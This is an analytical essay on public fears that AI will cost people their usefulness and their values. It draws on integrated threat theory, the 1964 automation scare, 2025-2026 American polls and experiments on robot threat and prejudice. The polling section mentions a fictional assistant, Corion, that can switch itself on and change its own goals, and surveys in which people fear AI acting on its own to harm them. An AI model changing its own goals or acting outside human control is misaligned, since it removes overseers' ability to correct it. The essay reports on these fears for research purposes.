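# Public fear that AI will cost humanity its place and its values, and what it means for future arrangements

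## What people fear, and why it matters for later arrangements

The public fears many things about artificial intelligence (AI), including fraud, surveillance, war and human extinction. Two of the more personal fears could come true without any malfunction. Some people fear that nobody will need them as machines improve, and others fear that the things they care about most will not survive the change. Both fears concern the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work and decision-making that people now do, and the rules everyone will have to live under afterwards.

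Relevance here means being needed by others, and people can lose it in three ways. A worker loses it when a client can get the same work from a machine. A citizen loses it when a government can raise revenue, fight wars and run its offices without her, and so no longer has to care about her consent. Theorists who expect this to happen in many small steps call it gradual disempowerment. A friend, parent or carer loses it when the people who used to come to them go to a chatbot. People also fear a loss of values, which happens when a community can no longer pass on what it cares about, or when what it cares about no longer shapes events, for instance because someone else decides what AI systems promote.

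A translator raising two children in a strict religious community could lose her relevance as a worker without losing her values, or the reverse. In one future, her clients all switch to AI translation, but a public income replaces her fees, and her congregation, school and family go on as before. In another, the courts insist on human translators and she has more work than she can manage, but her children take their questions about God and duty to an AI tutor whose maker decided how it would answer, and her way of life may end with her. A public income would not prevent that second loss, and a tutor that respected her faith would not bring back her clients.

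Products already in use make both futures easy to imagine. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use a web browser on their own, driverless vehicles, automated systems that make decisions in organisations, and chatbots that express emotion and that people use for company and mental health support. Kim's newspaper column *What the Luddites tell us about the US midterms* (November 2026) describes young American voters struggling to find jobs as AI spread, but gives no figures for how much AI contributed.

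### Realistic and symbolic threat

Social psychologists have terms for this difference. Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan proposed integrated threat theory in 2000 to explain prejudice between social groups. The theory deals with perceived threats, because people who believe that immigrants are taking their jobs will act on that belief whether or not it is true. It originally had four components, which a revision two years later reduced to two. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to a group's jobs, resources, power or safety. A symbolic threat is a perceived danger to its identity, values or distinctiveness.

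The line between realistic and symbolic threats is less clear than their names suggest. In *Intergroup Threats*, Stephan and Stephan (2016) define realistic threat as tangible harm, but they include embarrassment and "feeling inept" alongside theft and economic loss. The humiliation a translator feels because of a machine could therefore count as either kind of threat. They also hold that threat usually leads to hostility and discrimination, though under some conditions it can lead groups to try to settle a conflict productively.

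Researchers have applied the theory to AI by treating AI systems as an outgroup, a "them" as opposed to a human "us". Pauketat and colleagues list jobs, energy and human existence as the targets of realistic threat from AI, and human uniqueness, values and autonomy as the targets of symbolic threat. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, a study of patients' willingness to accept AI medical care, measured realistic threat by asking respondents whether AI would replace doctors' jobs and make it harder for medical graduates to find work. It measured symbolic threat by asking whether the system would overlook what was unique about their own condition.

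The theory about immigrants applies imperfectly to machines, because immigrants bring values of their own, whereas the values a chatbot expresses depend heavily on the company that trained it. The translator who worries about the AI tutor may object to the people who decided what it would tell her children rather than to the machine itself. The theory can miss this because it puts all humans on one side.

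### Where the fear comes from

Six sources of fear recur in debates about AI. The table sorts them by the kind of threat they mainly involve.

| Source of fear | Kind of threat | What the translator might fear |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Realistic | Her fees fall and she cannot pay the rent |
| Rank | Both | Her skill no longer earns good money or respect |
| Agency | Both | Systems she cannot question decide on benefits and school places |
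| Human distinctiveness | Symbolic | A machine does what she thought took a human mind |
| Passing on a tradition | Symbolic | Her children learn right and wrong from an AI tutor |
| Distrust of those in charge | Can feed either | She does not believe what a company or ministry promises her |

Lost income is the easiest of these to compensate, at least in principle, because money can replace it. Rank is harder to restore because it is a positional good, which one party can gain only if another loses it. Economic growth therefore does not create more of it. The English cloth shearers of the early nineteenth century served apprenticeships of at least seven years and, by Kim's account, earned four times an unskilled labourer's weekly wage for a four-day week. A shearing machine then took away both their pay and their standing. Shearers and stocking knitters, who became known as Luddites, broke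 the machines, and the government sent in 12,000 troops and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

Experiments have found traces of a worry about human distinctiveness in ordinary people. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Monin and Santoro split about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article about the AI revolution and the other read about trees, and then everyone rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think machines lack, such as personality, morality and relationships. Faced with a capable machine, people seem to define humanity more by what the machine can't do. That works only as long as there are things AI can't do, and a person who bases her sense of worth on them could lose it when the next model is released.

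Distrust differs from the other five fears because it is directed at people, and it makes the others worse. The translator could live without her fees if she were sure that the public income would still arrive in twenty years. If she thinks a future government will cut it, or the companies paying for it will leave the country, the offer does little to reassure her.

### The automation scare of 1964

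People have had similar fears before. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" among the American press and public in the mid-1960s, as computer-directed machines began to run assembly lines and do secretarial tasks. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists, academics and trade unionists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on the subject. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the car worker James Boggs and, with reservations, the economist Gunnar Myrdal.

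The three revolutions of the title were in weapons, in human rights and in what the committee called "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating machines. The committee was mainly concerned with cybernation. It argued that these machines could produce an almost unlimited quantity of goods with less and less labour, but that most people could get those goods only by earning a wage. People who lost their jobs would buy less, which would put others out of work, so poverty would persist despite the abundance. The committee cited an official unemployment rate that had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent during the decade, and a rate of about 30 per cent among Black teenagers. It estimated that some 8 million people who wanted work had none, twice the official count. It attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts.

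Its remedy was to cut the link between work and income and give every individual and family an adequate income as a matter of right. For the transition, it proposed nine further measures, including training 100,000 more teachers a year, public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, and government licensing to control the speed of automation. Boggs and another signatory, the economist Robert Theobald, dissented from this list. They thought machines would fill any new conventional jobs too, and that people would have to find new forms of "work" and leisure.

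Johnson asked Congress for a commission on automation on 9 March, before the memorandum, so the commission was not a reply to it (*Letter to the President of the Senate*, 1964). Congress approved the commission that August. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later wrote that its purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment" and noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists.

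In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress agreed that the pace of technological change had quickened. Output per hour worked in the private economy grew by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. If each worker produces about 3 percent more every year and the labour force grows by nearly 2 percent, total output has to grow by roughly 5 percent a year just to keep unemployment from rising, as long as working hours stay the same. The committee had used much the same arithmetic to conclude that it would become harder each year for demand to keep up, but the commission saw no evidence that technology would outrun demand in the coming decade, given adequate public policy. It wrote that technological change helped to determine who lost a job, while the growth of the whole economy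 determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

The practical proposals differed less than the diagnoses. The commission, too, wanted a guaranteed minimum income for families. It also wanted the government to offer useful public work to people nobody else would hire, and it recommended 14 years of free public education and a computerised national system for matching workers to jobs.

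Congress enacted neither the universal right to an income nor the guarantee of a public job. The government did cut taxes and loosen fiscal policy from early 1964, and the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, credited this with bringing unemployment down from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent. The blog Conversable Economist (2014) puts the rate at 3.8 percent in the month the report came out. The mass unemployment the committee had expected in the near future did not arrive.

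This counts against the memorandum, but not conclusively, because the committee had argued that military and space spending was hiding the true level of unemployment, and part of the later improvement came as the war in Vietnam intensified. Bowen expected the war to lower unemployment further. The commission limited its forecast to ten years and to machines that still left plenty for people to do. Its reasoning fails if AI systems can also do the new jobs that growth creates, a possibility Boggs and Theobald raised. The episode is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of imminent joblessness, but it doesn't show that they will always be wrong.

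### Why a good plan can fail

A coexistence arrangement is a set of rules under which groups with different values, and possibly AI systems, share the future. Anyone who designs one has to ask whether it is just (gives people what they are owed) and whether it would work (deliver what it promises). A separate question is whether it is acceptable, meaning that the people who would live under it would agree to it, given what they fear and whom they trust.

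People may support a rule that unjustly protects a frightened majority at the expense of a small minority, or a ban that is useless because no one can enforce it. They may also reject a plan that is fair, affordable and good for nearly everyone. The committee of 1964 complained that whenever an administration proposed to distribute resources better, many members of Congress objected that the measure broke with traditional principles. Part of the quarrel was about what an income is for and how a person comes to deserve one, and more money would not have settled that part. The translator might refuse a generous payment for a similar reason, if it came with the message that nobody needed anything from her.

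Better information would sometimes overcome such refusals, since people can be wrong about what a plan would do to them. But the person who refuses may also know something the designer does not, for instance that her community depends on its members needing one another's help, or that the body offering the guarantee has broken its promises before. Either way, the designer needs her agreement, or at least her tolerance, because people who feel that a settlement was forced on them can vote it out or sabotage it.

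Knowing that people fear AI is not enough to tell which policies they will support. Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults, who read about a fictional AI assistant named Corion. In the first, some participants read that Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals, and others read that it could do neither. The first group rated AI as slightly more harmful (by about 0.28 of a standard deviation) but were no more willing to ban advanced AI. Two later experiments that varied Corion's autonomy had the same pattern of results. Yet in all four, participants who saw more harm in AI also tended to favour bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

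A short text about an invented assistant may be too weak to change anyone's politics, and one of the bans in question, on "AI-enhanced humans", had little to do with Corion. In an earlier study, *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) tested how people react to robots that seem autonomous. According to Pauketat and colleagues, those descriptions did raise support for halting robotics research, along with both realistic and symbolic threat. The Corion questions also did not separate the two kinds of threat, so they cannot show which had grown. That distinction is more useful to a designer, because a person afraid for her income and a person afraid for her children's faith may both vote for the same ban, but quite different offers would be needed to change their minds.

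## The 2026 "Human Purpose in Peril" survey

From 14 to 18 May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina asked a nationally representative sample of 1,505 American adults whether AI would take away people's sense of purpose. Of these, 1,163 used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Rainie and Anderson (2026) published the results that September in *Human Purpose in Peril*.

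For the main question, respondents chose between two statements. Sixty-four percent chose the statement that AI undermines "our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% chose the statement that it lets people find "greater purpose and meaning" by freeing them from most routine tasks.

Most respondents (69%) also expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, including friendship and family (33% a lot, 36% somewhat). Only 15% were confident that people would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances, while 46% were not. 55% were not confident that people would still be able to think critically, and 50% doubted that most people would use AI appropriately.

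The Center's announcement of the survey overstates these answers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of adults thought AI was likely to "seriously diminish" purpose, agency and thinking, but the statement that 64% chose was only about purpose and did not include the word "seriously".

LLM users were much more positive about themselves. When they thought about AI, only 7% said they felt obsolete always or very often and 5% said they felt useless that often, compared with 45% who felt curious and 28% who felt optimistic. More users said AI had improved than worsened their motivation to learn new skills (52% to 5%), their critical thinking (42% to 8%) and their self-confidence (37% to 7%). Social skills had the weakest result, with 18% reporting improvement and 9% reporting decline.

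About half of users (51%) felt they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. The low figures for "obsolete" and "useless" leave out anyone who feels that way only now and then.

### Why users worry less about themselves

In October 2025, Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans for the organisation Clearer Thinking (*Study Report*), asking how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Some 35% were highly concerned about their own lives and 55% about society. A comparison of each person's two answers showed that 43% were more worried about society and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves.

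Other pollsters found a similar pattern. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 56% thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. On AI's effect on their own lives, they split 30% to 26%, and 43% saw no difference. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers did not think their own would disappear.

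These beliefs can all be true at once. If AI eliminated one job in five, most workers would keep theirs, and nearly everyone could still think it a disaster for the country. It is harder to explain why people who think AI has improved their own thinking expect it to weaken everyone else's. Some users probably overestimate how much chatbots have helped them, given how many also admit to taking shortcuts and depending on them.

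Concern for others explains only part of the gap, because many people also expect AI to hurt them personally. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 49% thought it was bad for them (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, up from the year before (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026).

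The responses also concern different times, since users described how they felt in May 2026, while the statement about purpose describes a future in which AI has replaced people in most tasks. Only 18% of adults in the Elon survey said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, and another 45% expected it to within five years. The translator may enjoy working with a chatbot while she still has plenty of clients, yet be quite sure that she will lose them.

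People are less gloomy about the future, though, when they can give a mixed answer. The Center ran a separate survey on work in August 2026, which Dünya's *Yapay zekâ daha çok işi yok edecek mi?* (2026) reports covered 1,158 adults. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) found that 34% of adults thought AI would make it harder for workers to flourish and lead meaningful lives five years from now, while 26% thought it would make it easier. Among recent LLM users, 30% said harder, 30% said easier, and 33% expected both effects equally.

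The May question about purpose had no such middle answer, which probably inflated the 64%. We can use the Center's 2025 poll to estimate by how much. That July, the research firm SSRS asked 1,005 adults how AI would affect various human qualities by 2035, and they could also answer "fairly equal positive and negative change", "little to no change" or "I don't know". In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025), 42% expected mostly negative change in "self-identity, meaning, and purpose in life" and 9% expected mostly positive change. About half chose one of the other three answers.

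Suppose opinion did not change between the two polls, and everyone who took a side in 2025 would have taken the same side in 2026. To produce a result of 64% to 36%, the half in the middle would have to split, with roughly 27 percentage points going to the hopeful statement and 22 to the other. So about a third of the 64% may be people who had mixed feelings or no opinion and had to pick something.

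The two statements differ in what they say about work as well as purpose. The first refers to AI "replacing" people in "most tasks", and the second to AI "freeing" them from "most routine tasks". A respondent who expects machines to take over skilled as well as routine work might choose the first because it matches her forecast, whatever she thinks will happen to people's sense of purpose.

The 46% who lacked confidence in people's future motivation and purpose are a better guide, because respondents to that question could also say they were neither confident nor unconfident, as 39% did. Together with the 42% from 2025, this suggests that between two-fifths and a half of American adults expect AI to damage people's sense of purpose. That is well below the headline figure, but optimists are still a small minority on both questions.

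Finally, LLM users chose to use LLMs. People who tried a chatbot and disliked it may have stopped, and people who lost their jobs to AI may avoid it. The 52% who say AI improved their motivation therefore cannot represent the population as a whole.

Self-selection explains much less of the fear for society, because most users share that fear. In the August survey, 65% of all adults agreed that people would lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful, as did 61% of those who had used an LLM in the past week. If weekly users made up about 65% of adults, as they did in May, the figure among everyone else would be about 72%, a real difference of 11 points. Agreeing with an "if" statement is weaker than predicting the outcome, but 62% of adults also expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling.

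Demonstrating how useful AI is would probably do little to win these people over. Most of them have used it, and many like it. They worry about other people or about a later stage of the transition, and a better chatbot doesn't address either concern.

### The evidence on shared values

The 2025 poll is also the best direct evidence on the fear for values, because one of its twelve items was "trust in widely shared values and cultural norms". Among respondents, 41% thought AI would mostly harm this trust and 9% thought it would mostly improve it. Another 26% expected equal harm and improvement, 10% expected little change and 15% did not know. Given the margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, people were about as worried about values as about purpose.

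Respondents were more worried about the qualities people use with one another. Social and emotional intelligence had the worst result of the twelve qualities, with 55% expecting mostly negative change and 9% mostly positive. For empathy and moral judgement, the figures were 49% and 8%. Lee Rainie, the Center's director, pointed out in Elon University's *Poll* that people often expect such "soft skills" to save them as machines improve. If people also respond to AI by stressing morality and relationships, as they did in the Stanford experiment, they are basing their sense of what makes them human on qualities they expect AI to weaken.

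The question about values concerns trust in *widely* shared values, which differs from the survival of a particular community's values. For a minority, the two can conflict. The translator's congregation might be pleased if the wider society lost faith in its norms, but horrified if its own children stopped believing in God. A respondent who said "more negative change" could also have had almost anything in mind, from chatbots that flatter people to fake news.

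The Center may also have pushed people towards dramatic answers by asking them to imagine changes to "our human operating system, our essence" in a "Humanity-Plus-AI future". But when it asked about the essence of being human as a whole, only 25% expected change mostly for the worse, while 41% expected good and bad in fairly equal measure and 20% did not know. People seem to find it easier to name particular losses than to conclude that humanity will be worse off overall.

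Expertise and education did not consistently go with less worry. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) had asked several hundred experts the same questions six months earlier, and they were somewhat more likely than the public to worry about trust in shared values. The public was more negative about curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Among the public, people with more education were also more pessimistic, which the Center called unusual because more educated people tend to be more hopeful about new technology.

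### How the fear compares with others

Americans are at least as worried about jobs as about purpose. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more. In the Center's August survey, 83% thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, commissioned a much larger survey, described in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself at 56% and misinformation at 52%. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27%.

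Anthropic has an interest in how people read these results, since it sells a product that people fear becoming dependent on. It described that fear as mostly theoretical because only about one in five of the people who had it said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the fear is misplaced. People who fear becoming dependent may use AI less as a result, and a teacher may be afraid for her pupils rather than herself. Other results were awkward for the company. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about building and deploying the technology.

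Travis M. asked participants to rate 16 concerns, none of which was about purpose. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Handing more and more control to AI ranked seventh, superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains) thirteenth and relationships with AI fifteenth. Only the possible suffering of AI systems scored below "somewhat concerned" on average. Many neighbouring items scored too closely for their exact order to mean much.

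The study also found that people who worried about one item tended to worry about the rest, with an average correlation of 0.48, and that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Some of the people who told Elon's pollsters that AI would undermine purpose may simply dislike AI, and might have agreed with any other complaint about it. It is therefore risky to read these percentages as separate counts of people who feel a realistic threat and people who feel a symbolic one.

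Fear of AI escaping human control may have grown during 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, in which most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more were worried about people using AI to harm others. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that by October the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, and about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, the pollsters asked different questions, and a person can worry about AI models causing harm without having the destruction of civilisation as a main fear.

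The table brings together results from several of these polls.

| Fear | Share of Americans | Type of question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Rated "high risk" | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH |
| Fewer jobs within 20 years | 71% | Prediction | Pew Research Center |
| Weaker bonds between people | 69% | "A lot" or "somewhat" | Rainie and Anderson |
| Loss of purpose | 64% | Choice of two statements | Rainie and Anderson |
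| People cannot make decisions without AI | 62% | Rated "high risk" | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH |
| Loss of independent thinking | 56% | Reported fear | Anthropic, in The Decoder |
| Loss of purpose | 42% | Five possible answers | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Less trust in shared values | 41% | Five possible answers | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Human extinction | 33% | Rated "high risk" | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH |
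| Rogue AI destroys civilisation | 27% | Reported fear | Anthropic, in The Decoder |

Loss of purpose appears twice, with results 22 points apart, so the type of question can matter as much as the fear itself. The survey is therefore weak evidence that Americans fear for their purpose more than for their independence of mind, or the reverse. But extinction and rogue AI rank low in both polls that included them alongside everyday fears.

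People who are worried about AI do not necessarily want to ban it. According to CBS News, very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the country had to compete with China and many hoped for medical discoveries. Americans wanted development to slow down, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

### Changes since 2021

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew changed the wording after the first survey, but this cannot explain the jump, because the December 2022 and August 2023 surveys used the same wording. The share who were more excited than concerned fell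 from 18% to 9% over the whole period.

The total has been stable since 2023, but McClain and Park (2026) found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has also caught up with that of older adults, rising from 61% to 73% in two years.

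Other pollsters also found that opinion worsened in 2026. Gallup (2026), which runs a yearly survey with Bentley University, reported that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young people. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs, but CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

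Americans grew more worried about AI while using it more. According to Elon University, weekly use of LLMs rose from 52% of adults in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. Among LLM users under 30, 36% had built their own AI agent. If experience with AI were enough to ease people's fears, young adults should be growing less worried.

Democrats and Republicans may be starting to divide over AI. In October 2025, Travis M. found no link between political views and overall concern. By September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. That same month, CBS News found that views did not closely follow party. In October, most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. The parties seem to disagree more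 about how serious and urgent the danger is than about what the government should protect.

### Where people trust AI more

All the surveys so far are American, and people in much of the world seem to view AI more favourably. The market research company Morning Consult measures net trust in AI brands, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. In its *AI Trust Report 2026*, net trust averaged about +50 points in Asia, Africa and South America, and almost all the distrust was in rich English-speaking countries. Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen over the year in nearly every country the company tracked. In Japan, each gained 15.5 percentage points in its share of users, and trust rose along with use.

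Asking people whether they trust a brand is a poor substitute for asking about purpose or values. Someone in Osaka may trust ChatGPT to answer correctly and still expect it to make her profession pointless, much as many American users like their chatbots but fear for society. The figures suggest that general hostility to AI is weaker in Asia, but they don't measure how many people there fear no longer being needed.

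Morning Consult's figures do not explain the difference. Asian religious or cultural attitudes to machines cannot account for equally high trust in Africa and South America, and wealth alone cannot account for the gap because Japan is rich. Familiarity might explain what happened in Japan, but in the United States people used AI more and became more worried. People who have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived may expect the same from AI. That would fit many fast-growing Asian economies, but not Japan, which has grown slowly for decades. The survey method may also explain some of the gap, since online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach educated city dwellers, who have more to gain from AI than others in their country.

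Distrust of the people in charge is another possible explanation. In the Center's August survey, 11% of American workers were highly confident that government agencies would help them if AI significantly affected their jobs, and 58% had little or no confidence. In May, 39% of Americans expected technology companies to be extremely or very effective in helping people adapt, a higher share than for universities, schools or employers. But people can believe that a company is able to help them and still doubt that it will put their interests first. If this distrust is weaker in Japan or India, people there might accept an arrangement that Americans would reject, even if they were just as afraid of losing their place.

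## Experiments on whether the threat of AI unites or divides people

Polls measure how many people fear AI, but not how that fear affects the way people treat one another. Some psychologists expect a shared non-human rival to make human groups kinder to each other, because a Christian and a Muslim have a lot in common compared with a robot. Others expect people who fear for their jobs to turn against those competing with them for the jobs that remain. Which prediction is right matters for coexistence arrangements, because groups with different values would have to agree on one while many of their members are afraid.

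### Robots as a common rival

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) argued in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* that robots could bring people together. People treat members of their own group better than outsiders, but they belong to several groups at once, from a family to the human species. If something makes them think about a larger group, people they used to see as outsiders become insiders. Jackson and colleagues expected robot workers to make people think about humanity, and they called the resulting closeness to all humans "panhumanism". A newspaper article, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020), compared this to the film *Independence Day*, in which people put aside their differences to fight off an alien attack.

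The team ran six studies with 3,312 people. In all of them, the outgroups included immigrants or people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation.

| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | Rated how anxious robots and various groups of people made them | Those more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 323 | Read that robots were taking human jobs, or that robots were a fad | Those who read about job losses were less prejudiced, by about 0.2 of a standard deviation |
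| 599 | Rated outgroup members as in-laws, managers, politicians, doctors and military commanders; half also rated a humanoid robot | Those who also rated a robot scored outgroup members 7.7 points higher out of 100 |
| 729 | Shared out bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robot workers | With robots present, the gap between White and Black workers fell from $4.67 to $1.29 |
| 583 | Wrote about the robot workforce, a time they felt anxious, or their breakfast | Those who wrote about robots identified with one more group on average, but were no less prejudiced |
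| 607 | Read about robots marrying people, taking jobs and running for office, or read a neutral text | Those who read about robots scored outgroup members 5.2 points higher out of 100 |

The pooled effect was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the experiment with news articles, people who read that robots were taking jobs would have refused an average of 0.38 out of four outgroups as neighbours, compared with 0.59 among people who read that robots were a fad.

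The bonus experiment came closest to measuring how people act. Each participant played the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 among 30 workers, which would be $100 each if split equally. Without robots, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers. With robots, the difference almost disappeared. The gap between White and Asian workers also narrowed, from $2.58 to $1.18, but this change could have been due to chance.

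Some of these results have simpler explanations than a new feeling of human unity. Someone who has just imagined a robot as a son-in-law may rate any human higher without feeling closer to that person. In the last study, the text asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which came close to telling them what the researchers were looking for. In the first study, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their answers before testing whether the link held up. This is a common correction for people who rate everything highly, but it can create negative correlations by itself.

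The writing task avoided most of these problems, and it produced no overall change in prejudice. Jackson and colleagues still saw some support for their theory, because writing about robots led people to identify with more groups, and people who identified with more groups were less prejudiced. But the second link is only a correlation, and it doesn't outweigh the lack of an overall effect. The team attributed the null result to chance or to an absorbing new task in which participants dragged the names of groups into boxes.

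In their own data on 37 countries, however, the countries that had automated fastest over 42 years also had the largest increases in open prejudice, and rising unemployment explained part of the link. Countries differ in many ways besides automation, so this comparison can't show that automation caused the increases. But it covers decades in which people really lost their jobs, whereas the experiments lasted minutes and no participant lost anything.

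### Machines as a cause of scarcity

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reported 12 studies with 31,581 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Seven of the studies used existing survey data collected in the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was more harmful to workers also tended to have more negative attitudes towards immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, the link remained after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about unions, inflation and companies moving jobs overseas, so general anxiety about employment does not fully explain it.

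In four further studies, people who worried about automation were more likely to support restrictions on immigration. They saw immigrants as a realistic threat, such as competition for jobs, and as a symbolic threat to their moral values, and both perceptions helped to explain their support for restrictions. The researchers proposed that worries about automation can make immigrants seem a symbolic threat because automation unsettles a group's values and status as well as its income, for instance by casting doubt on the belief that hard work earns a person a living. If they are right, the translator's neighbours could become more hostile to her religious community after losing their jobs, even if nobody in that community had competed with them.

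Most of this evidence is correlational, but the final study was an experiment. Participants read about a company that wanted to cut costs, then chose what percentage of different kinds of workers it should lay off. Some read that the company would restructure and shrink certain departments, and others that it would automate many tasks. Those who read about automation chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants.

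Eight studies reported in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) also suggest that fear of robots makes people less generous. In a 2012 survey of 26,751 Europeans, those who felt more threatened by robots were less supportive of humanitarian aid. In several experiments, participants who saw a video, wrote a text or read a news page about threatening robots became less willing to help others. Two of these experiments and a survey suggested that the reason was collective anxiety, or worry on behalf of one's whole group. In the only study that measured actual help, 161 people could write letters of encouragement to people in need, and those who felt threatened by robots helped less.

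Of these experiments, Xu and colleagues' is the closest to a replication of Jackson and colleagues' work. The researchers showed 400 people news pages based on the earlier team's materials and measured their willingness to help members of their own group or an outgroup. The threat of robots made participants less willing to help the outgroup but did not affect how they treated their own group. If robots had made everyone feel like part of one human group, the outgroup should have benefited most.

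### Why the results conflict

Jackson and colleagues suggested that the effect might depend on how people think about automation. A humanoid robot on a factory floor looks like a member of another group, so it may remind people of what humans have in common. A self-checkout counter may instead remind them that fewer jobs are available, because it looks like a way to save on wages.

The two best-known experiments fit this explanation. The bonus experiment, which made people more even-handed, told participants that everyone in the community had a job and that robots lived and worked beside humans with roughly equal status. Nobody had to lose more than part of a bonus. In the layoff experiment, which made people less even-handed, participants saw no robots and had to decide who would lose their job.

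This explanation cannot account for everything, because the two teams that used similar news pages about robots taking jobs also got opposite results. The difference may lie in what they measured. Jackson and colleagues asked readers how they felt about other groups, and feeling more tolerant takes no time or money. Xu and colleagues asked whether people would help, which usually takes one or the other. Even the generous treasurers in the bonus experiment gave away only a community's imaginary money. If this difference explains the results, groups might become friendlier towards each other during the transition but find it no easier to agree on who pays for what. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including where the researchers worked, so this remains a guess.

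Jackson and colleagues also thought people might blame immigrants only because they did not know that machines had taken their jobs. If so, telling them the real cause should help. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested a similar idea in three studies, described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). She gave people evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to American jobs, but their views on immigration and trade did not change.

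Loss of status may explain why correct information had so little effect. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) reports that, in a survey of six advanced economies, people who lost out from automation blamed migrants for their material worries. Buzzelli argues that they did so because they had lost status. People who have lost status may want to keep another group below them whatever caused the loss, and learning that a machine was responsible would not restore their position.

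A loss of control may have similar effects. *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* reports three experiments with 1,128 people in China. People who read that robots might take over human jobs felt less in control of their lives, and those who felt less in control more strongly preferred strict social hierarchies (Dolan, 2026, *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*). The psychologists argued that a clear ranking makes other people's behaviour more predictable. Among participants who were asked to write about a time when they had been in control, the threat did not increase the preference for hierarchy.

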